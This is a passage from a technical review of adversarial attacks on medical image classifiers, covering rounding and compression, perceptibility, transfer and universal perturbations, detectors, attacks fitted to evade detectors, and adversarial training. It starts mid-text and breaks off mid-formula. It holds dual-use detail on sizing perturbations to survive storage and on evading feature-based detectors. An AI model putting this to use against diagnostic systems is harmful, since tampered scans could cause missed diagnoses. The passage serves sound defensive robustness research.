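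Carlini and Wagner found that rounding to whole grey levels rarely affects FGSM at a budget of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, but they couldn't ignore it for their own, much smaller perturbations. They therefore counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding. Their average perturbation of about one grey level on ImageNet photographs was thus measured on images that an 8-bit file can store.

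*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) describes the difficulty formally. A classifier in use converts whole pixel values to its network's own scale. An attacker who computes an altered image on that scale must convert it to whole pixel values before submitting it, so the network doesn't receive the exact numbers that the attacker computed.

The method of rounding matters too. *DMS* (2024) lists three that programs use: rounding up, rounding to the nearest whole number, and truncating, which drops the digits after the decimal point. Truncating turns 100.3 into 100 but 99.7 into 99, so a perturbation of 0.3 grey levels would vanish wherever it brightened a pixel and grow to a whole level wherever it darkened one. An experimenter who saved images this way and reported a budget of 0.3/255 would really have tested 1/255.

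Radiology files often store 12 bits per pixel, which gives 4,096 levels. A change of 1/255 is then about 16 levels, and 0.3/255 is about 5, so rounding hardly matters. But a classifier may use a much narrower part of the range. CT scans record how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays in Hounsfield units, on a scale where water is 0 and air is −1,000. To show soft tissue, software may select a window 400 units wide and stretch it from black to white. A change of 1/255 is then about 1.6 units, and the files usually store whole units.

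| Storage | Stored steps in 1/255 | Stored steps in 0.3/255 | Does 0.3/255 survive rounding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit image | 1 | 0.3 | no |
| CT in whole units, window of 400 | 1.6 | 0.47 | no |
| CT in whole units, window of 1,500 | 5.9 | 1.8 | yes |
| 12-bit image, full range | 16 | 4.8 | yes |
| 16-bit image, full range | 257 | 77 | yes |

Software may also reduce an image with a higher bit depth to 8 bits before classifying it. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) rescaled a hospital's 16-bit X-rays to match those from two public collections, which were already 8-bit.

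Converting an image from finer values to whole grey levels doesn't erase a perturbation already in it. The original values lie between whole levels, so a small change moves some of them across a rounding threshold. A value of 100.1 that rises by 0.3 still becomes 100, but 100.3 rises to 100.6 and becomes 101. If the fractions are evenly spread, a change of 0.3 moves about 30% of the pixels by a whole level and leaves the rest unchanged. The average change is still 0.3, so the effect on the margin is roughly the same as before the conversion.

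A change of 1.6 Hounsfield units is small compared with ordinary scanner noise, which in abdominal CT commonly has a standard deviation of 10 to 20 units. That noise wouldn't necessarily mask the perturbation's effect, because it is already in the image when the attacker computes the gradient, and its direction is almost unrelated to the slopes. In the illustrative network, independent noise of 15 units at every pixel would typically shift the margin by about 0.15, while a change of 1.6 units in the worst direction would shift it by 5.9.

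### Compression and resizing

DICOM, the standard format for medical images, allows two common kinds of lossy compression, JPEG and JPEG2000. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strengths of the fine patterns most heavily. This rounding can remove a faint perturbation.

Tests of this effect mainly used ordinary photographs. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016), compression often restored the correct label after a small FGSM perturbation but failed after larger ones. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) describes similar tests on CIFAR-10 and pictures of traffic signs. The lightest compression, JPEG at quality 100, provided most of the benefit. Compression easily removed DeepFool's perturbations, which are barely large enough to change the label.

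Larger perturbations survive compression much better. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) cites a test in which Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM to change each pixel by up to 16 grey levels. Even at a JPEG quality of 10 out of 100, compression undid at most 30% of the successful attacks. JPEG2000 may work somewhat better. In *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018), both formats raised accuracy on images attacked with FGSM and BIM, but JPEG2000 raised it more, especially at high compression.

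Lossy compression is most likely to stop perturbations of about one grey level, the kind that make white-box attacks on medical classifiers so striking. An attacker could respond with a larger perturbation, as long as nobody noticed it. Many radiology archives use lossless compression, which offers no protection because it leaves every pixel value intact.

Compression can damage a perturbation only if it happens after the perturbation is added. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) reports attacks on images that were already compressed. JPEG alone lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 80.1% to 66.3%. PGD attacks lowered it to 9.7% on uncompressed images and 1.0% on compressed ones. The accuracy of a vision transformer under attack was 5.1% on uncompressed images and 0.6% on compressed ones. Compression had apparently made the networks easier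 to attack by moving the images closer to a class boundary.

Resizing is another obstacle. X-ray detectors produce images that are often thousands of pixels wide, while the networks in these experiments usually take images 224 to 512 pixels wide. Nearly all the experiments altered the image after resizing, and Bortsova and colleagues state that they assume the altered input goes directly into the network. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) explains that cropping and rescaling can disrupt an attack because they move the perturbation, and its effect depends on its position.

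But some small changes survive resizing. When software shrinks an image by averaging blocks of pixels, a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel cancels out, while a change that is the same across a whole block remains at full strength. Averaging also weakens the protection from rounding. The average of several whole grey levels can be a fraction, and if the software keeps that fraction, a change of less than half a level can reach the network from an 8-bit file.

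Some perturbations still have an effect after much larger changes to the image. When Kurakin and colleagues printed attacked photographs and photographed the prints, part of the attack's effect remained.

### What can people see?

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues ran a small observer test with three tiles from kidney cancer slides, attacking each with PGD at 50 strengths, from an ε of 0 to 0.5. One doctor, who didn't know the strengths, sorted the tiles by whether they had visible noise. A curve fitted to the answers gave the thresholds already mentioned, about 48 grey levels for perturbations computed on ResNet-50 and 33 for those computed on the vision transformer. PGD had a 50% success rate against ResNet-50 at 0.38 grey levels, less than a hundredth of that model's threshold.

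Bortsova and colleagues found much lower thresholds when they compared original and altered images side by side. Their pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so an ε of 0.02 was about 2.6 grey levels. At that size, they could see a subtle change on chest X-rays but almost none on retinal photographs or stained tissue. Changes to those last two image types became noticeable between 2.6 and 7.7 grey levels, the largest size in the experiment.

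Bortsova and colleagues also computed the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the local brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. The same ε gave different SSIM values for the three kinds of image, and FGSM always gave lower values than PGD. They note that there is no agreed SSIM value at which people begin to notice a change, and recommend a blinded study with medical experts instead.

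The table compares, in grey levels, these thresholds with the budgets at which white-box attacks worked, assuming that those budgets refer to pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Images | How people viewed them | Change becomes visible at | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stained tissue | alone | 33 to 48 | about half succeed at 0.4 |
| Stained tissue | beside the original | 2.6 to 7.7 | about half succeed at 0.4 |
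| Retinal photographs | beside the original | 2.6 to 7.7 | nearly all succeed below 1 |
| Chest X-rays | beside the original | 2.6 or less | over 99% succeed at 0.3 |

The two results for tissue differ mainly because faint noise is much easier to spot beside a clean copy than in a single image of a busy texture. A doctor at work normally has no clean copy, so the side-by-side thresholds are probably too strict for clinical practice. The thresholds of 33 and 48 may be too generous, since they come from one person and three tiles. This uncertainty hardly matters for white-box attacks, which succeed below even the strict thresholds. It matters much more for attackers who don't have the network and need larger changes.

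### Attacking a network from the outside

An attacker who lacks the target model's parameters can still attack it by querying it or by transferring perturbations from a substitute network, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) calls the surrogate. In a pure transfer attack, the attacker sends no trial images to the target.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested the first approach with Square Attack. At a budget of 0.38 grey levels, it succeeded on 24.0% of tiles with ResNet-50 and 3.1% with the vision transformer. PGD succeeded on about twice as many tiles with ResNet-50 and about five times as many with the vision transformer. Square Attack uses the network's scores and may need thousands of trials per image, which a hospital system might not allow.

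Bortsova and colleagues studied the second approach, which they consider the most realistic for medical systems. They trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 networks to detect diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, 14 diseases in chest X-rays, and metastatic breast cancer in stained lymph node tissue. Some networks started from ImageNet weights and others from random ones. They also split the patients in each collection in half, so that a surrogate could be trained on either the target's own training images or images from other patients.

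The table gives the target's AUC after transfer attacks with a budget of 2.6 grey levels. Each AUC under attack is averaged over the FGSM and PGD attacks and both network designs.

| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pretrained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pretrained, different designs | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
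| Not pretrained, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Not pretrained, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Not pretrained, different designs | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Not pretrained, same design, other patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Not pretrained, different designs, other patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

When the surrogate and target retinal networks had the same design, ImageNet weights and training images, the transfer attack reduced the target's AUC to 0.00. Every mismatch between them weakened the attack. With different designs, training images from different patients and no pretraining, the AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.66. It was 0.80 when the surrogate also had half as much training data.

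Bortsova and colleagues shuffled each perturbation's values among the pixels to check that the pattern, and not just the added noise, caused the drop in performance. At the same budget, the shuffled versions lowered the retinal AUC by only 0.01 and left the other two AUCs unchanged.

Pretraining on ImageNet helped the attacker on retinal photographs and chest X-rays but not on tissue images. It also improved accuracy on unaltered images most on the retinal task, a little on the chest task and not at all on the tissue task. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that networks that benefit more from pretraining keep more of what they learned from it, which makes their class boundaries more alike. This explanation is plausible, but three tasks are too few to establish the link. The attacker also has to match the target's starting point. On retinal photographs, a surrogate trained from random weights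 lowered the AUC of a pretrained target of the same design only from 0.94 to 0.80.

Targets trained on little data resisted transfer attacks better, though sometimes because they were already poor classifiers. A retinal network trained from random weights on about 3,900 photographs had an AUC of 0.60 under attack, but its AUC was only 0.61 before the attack, which made it nearly useless. A tissue network trained on about 15,000 patches is better evidence of resistance, because its AUC fell only from 0.81 to 0.78. Pretraining raised the retinal network's AUC to 0.88, but an attack built on a surrogate of the same design, trained on other patients, reduced it to 0.13.

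A real attacker may face larger mismatches than these. The "other patients" came from the same public collection, with the same kinds of camera and the same labelling. A network trained on one hospital's private scans could differ more from anything an outsider can build. But many medical networks start from the same few pretrained designs, which helps the attacker.

Nobody can test a system against every surrogate that an attacker might train. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, therefore propose testing with a small set of surrogates, some with internal representations very similar to the target's and some with very different ones. A test with only one surrogate could easily miss a weakness that another would expose.

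### One perturbation for many images

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors on many images. The usual algorithm starts with an empty pattern and adjusts it for one image after another, keeping its total size below a limit. An attacker could then add the same pattern to scans taken after it was computed.

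Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, showed that the images used to compute an attack pattern need not be medical. They computed patterns from 100,000 ordinary photographs and tested them on networks that classify skin lesions, retinal OCT scans and chest X-rays. All the networks had started from ImageNet weights, so the researchers expected them to react to photographs and scans in similar ways.

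The patterns for skin lesions and X-rays had an L2 norm 4% as large as an average image's. They changed the label of roughly 80% of skin images with Inception-v3, 70% with ResNet-50 and 30 to 50% with VGG16. They changed about 50% of X-ray labels with all three networks. This is a serious failure because the changed labels were mostly missed cases of pneumonia. The pattern made the networks call most X-rays normal, and half the test images were normal already.

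When Minagi and colleagues designed patterns to produce the label "normal", 96% to 100% of the X-rays received it, compared with about 55% with random patterns of the same size. The label "pneumonia" was harder to force, and patterns computed from ImageNet photographs succeeded on 60 to 75% of the X-rays. For skin lesions, success also depended on the network. A pattern designed to produce the label "melanoma" worked on about 97% of images with Inception-v3 but only 10.5% with VGG16, hardly more than a random pattern.

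These perturbations were much larger than one grey level. For OCT scans, the limit was 8% of the largest pixel value in an average image, or about 20 grey levels if that value is close to white. An L2 norm of 4% means a typical change of about 6 grey levels per pixel in an image with a typical brightness of 150. Minagi and colleagues describe the patterns as almost imperceptible but do not report testing this with observers.

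Training the networks from random weights reduced the effect but did not remove it. Patterns computed from ImageNet photographs, even when made twice as large, changed only 50.0% of labels on skin images and 22.2% on X-rays. On OCT scans, they changed 75.3%, as many as patterns computed from the medical training images.

The attack in this experiment doesn't require patients' images, but it does require access to the network, because the algorithm uses the target's gradients. Minagi and colleagues argue that this is a modest requirement, since researchers publish many medical networks and hospitals share networks to avoid sharing patient data. If a commercial product's parameters were hidden, an attacker would have to compute the pattern on a surrogate network, and they didn't test whether it would then transfer to the target.

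### High transfer rates in a 2026 study

Curl and colleagues report far more successful transfer attacks than Bortsova and colleagues found. They tested four convolutional networks and three vision transformers on skin, tissue, retinal and chest images, using seven attacks and perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. They used each network as a surrogate to attack the others of its type. The table gives the range of average success rates across the five budgets.

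| Networks | White-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 93.1 to 94.1% | 75.5 to 79.0% |
| Vision transformers | 99.5 to 100% | 91.4 to 92.8% |

The attacks' success rates barely changed as the maximum perturbation size grew sixteenfold. Curl and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends little on the size of the perturbation, and that an attacker with one vision transformer could reliably fool other vision transformers.

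A simpler explanation is that the networks were wrong before the attack. Curl and colleagues loaded networks with ImageNet weights and didn't train them on the medical images, then counted every wrong label after the perturbation as a success. A network that has never learned the labels would be wrong about 80% of the time with five equally common classes, 86% with seven and 89% with nine, whatever the size of the perturbation. They don't report the networks' accuracy on unaltered images, which could rule this out. Transfer attacks on the transformers had a 100% success rate on chest X-rays, which also seems more likely to come from networks that were always wrong than from a perfect attack.

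The best transfer attack in the study combined the gradients of several surrogates and succeeded on 92.3% of images, compared with about 81% for each of the others. Curl and colleagues describe it as combining all the surrogates of one type, and those same networks were also the targets. The attack therefore seems to have used the target's own gradients, which would mean it was not a pure transfer attack.

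The study is weak evidence about the risk to trained medical classifiers, and its flat curves don't show that a perturbation budget of 2/255 is enough. Bortsova and colleagues tested networks that had learned their tasks and found that larger budgets did more damage in most cases.

### How much larger must the budget be without the model?

An attacker who can only query the network seems to need a perturbation a few times as large as a white-box attacker does. In the tissue experiment of Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, the query-based Square Attack at 0.38 grey levels did about as well as white-box PGD at 0.12 on ResNet-50 and at 0.06 on BiT, the larger ResNet, a factor of about three to six. All these perturbations are small enough to be rounded away in an 8-bit file, and the factor may be different for larger ones.

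Transfer attacks need larger perturbations than white-box attacks, and how much larger depends on how closely the surrogate matches the target. On retinal photographs, white-box attacks needed changes of less than one grey level, while 2.6 grey levels were enough for a transfer attack whose surrogate shared the target's design, pretraining and training images. Finlayson and colleagues also used closely matched surrogates. Their transfer attacks were similarly effective on retinal photographs at about five grey levels, but less effective on chest X-rays and skin lesions.

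Without pretraining, even 7.7 grey levels did not produce a complete failure. At that budget, the AUC was 0.33 to 0.34 for the retina, 0.45 to 0.52 for the chest and 0.33 to 0.36 for tissue, averaged over surrogates of the same and different designs trained on the same images as the target. A transfer attack would therefore need more than seven times the white-box budget to match the white-box results on retinal photographs. It would need more than 25 times the budget on chest X-rays, where Ma and colleagues needed at most 0.3 grey levels. Both factors are rough because they compare different networks and because the chest network of Ma and colleagues was a poor classifier. Even a larger budget may not be enough to match the white-box results, because the chest AUC under FGSM stopped falling at about 5 grey levels.

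Perturbations of these sizes largely survive rounding to whole grey levels, but they can be visible. Bortsova and colleagues note that their perturbations became visible before the transfer attacks became highly effective, and suggest that medical systems may not be very easy to attack from outside. But an attack can do harm without succeeding on every image. At 2.6 grey levels, a chest classifier's AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.65, even though the attacker's model had a different design and was trained on other patients' X-rays. That drop removed two fifths of the classifier's advantage over guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5.

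## Can the attack be detected, or the weakness trained away?

A hospital could try to reject attacked images before its classifier labels them, or it could use a classifier trained to be less sensitive to small changes. Ma and colleagues found that simple detectors could separate attacked images from clean ones almost perfectly, but the attacks they tested were designed only to change the label. Later attacks designed to fool the detector as well got past several kinds of detector.

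### How a detector finds an attacked image

Each layer of a network turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, called features. Ma and colleagues used networks whose last layer before the scores produced 128 features. They attacked the test images that each network had classified correctly and recorded the features of the clean and attacked versions. They then trained detectors on about four fifths of the test images and tested them on the rest, only 107 images for skin lesions.

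Their best detector used kernel density, which measures how close an image's features are to those of training images from the same class. If the network assigns image x to class k, the density is

KD(x) = (1/|Xₖ|) Σ exp(−‖z(x) − z(x′)‖² / σ²)

Here Xₖ is the set of training images in class k, the sum runs over every image x′ in that set, and z gives an image's features. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution falls with distance. With σ = 1, a training image at a distance of 0.5 contributes 0.78 and one at 3 contributes 0.0001. A clean image usually has many close neighbours and so a high density. If an attack makes the network label a healthy retina as diseased but leaves its features far from those of real diseased retinas, the density is close to zero.

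The table gives the range of each detector's AUC, in percent, from worst to best across the attacks FGSM, BIM, PGD and CW. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random attacked image as more likely to have been attacked than a random clean one.

| Detector | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 100.00 | 99.29 to 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Random forest on the features | 99.97 to 100.00 | 99.97 to 100.00 | 98.65 to 99.78 |
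| Support vector machine on rounded features | 98.87 to 99.95 | 87.63 to 99.16 | 86.53 to 95.45 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 94.20 to 99.63 | 78.40 to 96.92 | 64.83 to 95.90 |

The paper's headline figure of "over 98%" applies to the first two detectors. The last detector, which compares an image's distances to its nearest neighbours at every layer, was much worse at detecting FGSM attacks.

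Detectors trained on FGSM or PGD alone also recognised the other attacks, with an AUC of 100%. However, Ma and colleagues trained and tested these detectors on the same underlying images, changing only the attack, which made the test easier.

On photographs, the same methods often had an AUC below 80% against some attacks. Ma and colleagues suggest that medical images activate only a small area of a network's deep layers, so any distortion elsewhere stands out. For a few examples, they also mapped which parts of an image the network relied on. In a photograph of a cat, the attack moved the network's focus from the ear to the face, while in medical images it moved the focus from the lesion to irrelevant areas. *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wasserman, 2022) reports dark blotches in perturbations of retinal photographs. Wasserman's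 guess is that such visible patterns make the attacks easy to detect.

As a third explanation, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* that ordinary attacks keep pushing the features in one fixed direction until they become outliers. PGD, for example, keeps raising the loss after the label has changed. This explanation fits the table, where the weakest attack, FGSM, was the hardest to detect. It also suggests that an attacker could avoid detection by pushing the features less far.

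### Detectors for cancer images

Joel and colleagues compared five detectors on lung CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. Two were complete networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, which took the image as input. The other three were simpler classifiers that used features from a DenseNet-121. Joel and colleagues trained all five on clean images and images attacked with BIM. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three of the five against PGD at a budget of 0.004, or about one grey level. Guessing would give 50%.

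| Detector | CT | Mammogram | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 100 | 90.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 80.5 |
| Random forest | 90.6 | 67.1 | 86.9 |

Smaller perturbations were harder to detect. Training the detectors on smaller perturbations helped until the perturbations became too small for the detectors to learn to tell altered images from unaltered ones. Joel and colleagues argue that this matters little because small perturbations also do less damage. That is only partly reassuring, since a perturbation of 0.002 was enough to reverse most of the correct predictions in their earlier experiment.

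The study also compared detection with adversarial training. On an equal mixture of clean and attacked images, the undefended classifiers labelled about 50% of the images correctly. The table shows how each defence changed that accuracy.

| Defence | CT | Mammogram | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 75.63 | 76.43 | 74.07 |
| Adversarial training | 75.76 | 66.61 | 87.88 |
| Both | 77.59 | 70.36 | 79.99 |

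These accuracies measure different things. An adversarially trained classifier had to label every image, whereas attacked images that a detector correctly rejected were left out of the calculation. A perfect detector would therefore restore the classifier's clean accuracy, even though patients whose scans it rejected would still have no diagnosis.

The detector also raised many false alarms on the MRI scans. The classifier's accuracy on clean scans was 92.4% without the detector and 74.07% with it. If the detector was right on 90% of these images too, it must have rejected about a fifth of the clean scans and missed very few attacks.

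### Attacks fitted to the detector

All these detectors were tested against attacks that were not designed to evade them. An attacker who knows how a detector works can craft a perturbation that both fools the classifier and makes the image's features look normal.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues do this with a hierarchical feature constraint. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023) describes the procedure. The attacker first models the features of clean images from the target class as a set of bell-shaped clusters, separately for each layer. At each step of BIM, the attack finds the most probable cluster m for the image's current features and tries to increase

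ln(πₘ · N(fˡ(x) | μₘ, Σₘ))

at every layer l, while also pushing the image towards the wrong label. Here fˡ(x) is the list of features at that layer, N is the bell-shaped distribution with centre μₘ and spread Σₘ, and πₘ is the cluster's share of the clean images. The expression is largest when the features are typical of the wrong class.

An attack can greatly change the features near a network's output while barely changing the image. Yao, He and Zhou (2021), in *Medical Aegis*, tested how far the BIM attack could move the features of a ResNet-50 by changing each pixel by at most four grey levels. On clean retinal photographs, the average feature value just before the output was 0.425. BIM could raise it to 2.471 or lower it to 0.087. In the first block of layers, it could change the average by only 7 to 11%.

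Yao and colleagues then used attacks with the hierarchical constraint against several detectors on retinal photographs. The table compares their results with those of Ma and colleagues for ordinary attacks. The last column gives the share of fitted attacks that each detector caught when set to reject 10% of clean images.

| Detector | Attack | AUC, ordinary | AUC, fitted | Caught, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
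| Kernel density | BIM | 100.00 | 46.9 | 1.4% |
| Kernel density | PGD | 100.00 | 57.5 | 0.5% |
| Kernel density | CW | 100.00 | 46.2 | 0.8% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | BIM | 99.63 | 76.0 | 27.1% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | PGD | 99.52 | 82.8 | 43.5% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CW | 99.20 | 71.8 | 20.0% |

The kernel-density detector became useless. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far features lie from the centre of their class, had an AUC of 0.7 to 5.2%, so it scored nearly all the attacked images as more normal than real ones. A defender could reject images that look too typical, but the attacker could then aim for an average distance.

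The two sets of results come from different networks and different collections of retinal photographs. The fitted attacks could also change each pixel by up to 16/256, or about 16 grey levels, which gives an attacker far more freedom than a limit of one grey level. The table therefore doesn't show how well the detectors would do against a fitted attack limited to one grey level.

Yao and colleagues propose a defence that uses the early layers, which are harder to manipulate. It compresses each image with JPEG at quality 80, then applies a detector to features from both early and late layers. They trained the detector against attacks designed to fool it. In their own tests, its AUC was at least 98.7% against fitted attacks, including ones that used the detector's parameters. This is much better than the older detectors, but all the fitted attacks relied on gradients, or on approximate gradients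 for the JPEG step. A fitted attack that needs no gradients, run by another group, would be a good check.

### Training on perturbed images

Adversarial training changes the classifier instead of adding a detector. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on clean images small. Adversarial training makes the average loss small on the worst permitted version of each image:

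min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

E is the average over the training images, f_θ is the network and δ is the perturbation. The computer takes a small batch of images, runs PGD on each to approximate the maximum, adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and repeats with the next batch. With ten PGD steps, each adjustment takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

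Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, show why this should help. For a small ε,

worst loss ≈ L(x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁

Adversarial training therefore penalises the many small slopes that an attack adds up.

The attacks used in training have to be updated as the network changes. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) describes a simpler procedure, which generates attacked X-rays with a diffusion model (a type of image generator), adds them to the training set and retrains the classifier. The retrained classifier may handle those images and still fail on new perturbations computed against it.

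TRADES is a variant that separates accuracy on clean images from stability under attack. It minimises

L(f_θ(x), y) + β · max over x′ of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

where x′ is any image within the budget, p(x) is the list of probabilities for image x, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two such lists differ. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 after the worst perturbation. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 1 the total is 0.33, and with β = 6 it is 1.46, nearly all of which comes from the change in the probabilities. A larger β therefore favours stability over clean accuracy.

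### How large should the training budget be?

If the perturbations used in adversarial training are too large, they can erase the visible signs of disease. Suppose a faint nodule makes a patch of an X-ray six grey levels brighter. An attack that can change each pixel by three grey levels (3/255) can darken the patch in a patient with the nodule and brighten the same patch in a healthy patient. Both images now show a nodule at half strength, but one is labelled "nodule" and the other "no finding". No network can classify both correctly, so training pushes the network to ignore that sign.

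The budget should therefore stay below half the contrast of the faintest sign the classifier has to find, measured after any resizing and on the brightness scale the network uses. It also has to be at least as large as the attacks the training is meant to stop. If a sign changes pixels by less than two grey levels, no budget can meet both conditions for an attack of one grey level, so the developer has to choose between using the sign and resisting the attack.

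Dong and colleagues trained a network to find 14 diseases on chest X-rays, using the same 8,000 training images each time. The table shows how the budget affected the AUC, in percent.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.0 | 23.3 | 14.0 | 11.7 |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 51.7 | 30.4 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 71.4 | 67.1 | 53.1 | 35.5 |

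Halving the training budget raised the clean AUC by 2.2 points and lowered the AUC under an attack of one grey level by only 1.2 points. An average over 14 diseases can hide a serious loss on one of them, so a developer should check the faintest signs separately. Dong and colleagues describe another approach, Increasing Margin Adversarial training, which adjusts the budget for each image during training so that excessively strong perturbations don't mislead the network.

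### Does adversarial training make diagnosis worse?

Han and colleagues found that adversarial training caused almost no loss of accuracy on chest X-rays. They trained ResNet-50 on 191,027 X-rays from CheXpert, using ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.005, or about 1.3 grey levels. They also used 6,691 patches from lung CT scans and 3,081 slices from knee MRI scans, splitting each set into training and test images.

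Han and colleagues changed batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's features using their average and spread and then applies a learned scale and shift. Clean and attacked images produce different features, so one set of scaling values may suit neither. Their network has one set for clean images and another for attacked images, and shares all other parameters.

With a single set of scaling values, adversarial training significantly lowered the AUC on the CT and MRI images, but the drop was smaller on the X-rays. With two sets, the AUC did not differ significantly from that of ordinary training on any of the three collections. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the network with two sets performed almost as well as the ordinary one but did slightly worse on some findings, such as an enlarged heart. It was also less accurate and less stable on pneumonia, which appeared in only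 2.4% of the CheXpert images.

Han and colleagues found no significant difference in AUC on CheXpert, but a modest loss could easily have gone unnoticed, because the test set had only 202 X-rays and they counted a difference as significant only if p was below 0.001. The external test, with over a hundred times as many X-rays, is more informative.

The network gets its accuracy on clean images by using the scaling values for clean images, but training against attacks uses the other set. In a hospital, nobody tells the network whether an image has been tampered with. Han and colleagues report that the loss surface changes dramatically when they switch sets, so using the clean set for every image may lose much of the robustness. Choosing the set for each image would require a detector, which an attacker could try to fool.

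Adversarial training also improved saliency maps, which six radiologists rated from 0 to 5 for how well they pointed to the disease. For X-rays, the average rating was 0.57 with ordinary training, 2.20 with adversarial training and 2.69 with two sets of scaling values.

Dong and colleagues found a clear loss of accuracy on retinal photographs. They trained two-class ResNet-18 networks with five methods, using a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested them with AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy in percent. MART gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies, MPAdvT is a method for diagnostic networks, and HAT is designed to preserve accuracy on unperturbed images.

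| Training | Retina, clean | Retina, 1/255 | Retina, 8/255 | Skin, clean | Skin, 1/255 | Skin, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3 | 12.8 | 0.0 | 64.9 | 36.9 | 1.6 |
| PGD | 58.8 | 57.5 | 42.1 | 61.2 | 57.9 | 34.8 |
| TRADES | 62.1 | 58.3 | 25.4 | 62.3 | 58.0 | 18.9 |
| MART | 55.0 | 54.6 | 49.2 | 61.1 | 58.9 | 32.3 |
| MPAdvT | 59.5 | 58.7 | 42.7 | 61.2 | 58.2 | 35.7 |
| HAT | 62.5 | 56.7 | 20.0 | 68.6 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

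Every method made the networks much more robust at one grey level, but on retinal photographs the methods lowered accuracy on clean images by 9 to 16 percentage points. MART did best on these photographs at 8/255, with 55.0% accuracy on clean images and 49.2% under attack. A network that gave every image the more common label would do about as well, because it would be right at least half the time and no attack could change its answers.

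The ranking of the methods also depends on the network. When classifying four grades of retinopathy, a ResNet-18 trained with HAT was only 1.7% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255, the worst result of the five methods. The much larger Wide-ResNet-28-10 trained with HAT was 43.9% accurate under the same attack, the best of the five. Its accuracy on clean images was 61.2%, compared with 63.7% after ordinary training.

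Several differences could explain why Han and colleagues found so little loss. Compared with Dong and colleagues, who had 960 retinal photographs, they used a training budget about a sixth as large and about 200 times as many images. They also measured AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off between two labels, whereas accuracy can fall when the cut-off shifts. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because the 14-disease network lost no AUC with only 8,000 images. But that network was weak to begin with, and the perturbed images may have helped it, as any extra variety in training can.

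More recent results with AutoAttack also suggest a moderate loss of accuracy. The networks that Mouton and colleagues trained in 2026 with a budget of 4/255 lost 2 to 12 points of balanced accuracy on clean images. In Rodriguez and colleagues' earlier experiment, the loss on chest X-rays was 3 to 12 points.

For vision-language models, protection seems weaker so far. Dong and colleagues applied three kinds of adversarial training to a version of CLIP trained on radiology images, then tested it on datasets it hadn't seen. The best version had an AUC of 0.702 on clean images from ChestX-ray14 but only 0.541 under a 20-step PGD attack, little better than guessing. The same attack lowered its AUC on CheXpert from 0.866 to 0.694. AutoAttack might have lowered both scores further.

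Wasserman added an attention block, which weights some parts of an image more than others, to two network designs and tested them only with PGD. His ResNet-50 for pneumothorax was still 80.5% accurate at ε = 0.32, with or without the block. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that size is about 82 grey levels, far more than an undefended network should withstand. Either the attack failed or the networks were giving nearly every X-ray the same label.

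### Defences with a guarantee

A certified defence proves that no perturbation below a certain size, even one found by a better attack, can change the label. Randomised smoothing, the best-known method for large networks, adds different random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common label.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for this method. In the form that *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) gives, the certified radius is

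R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

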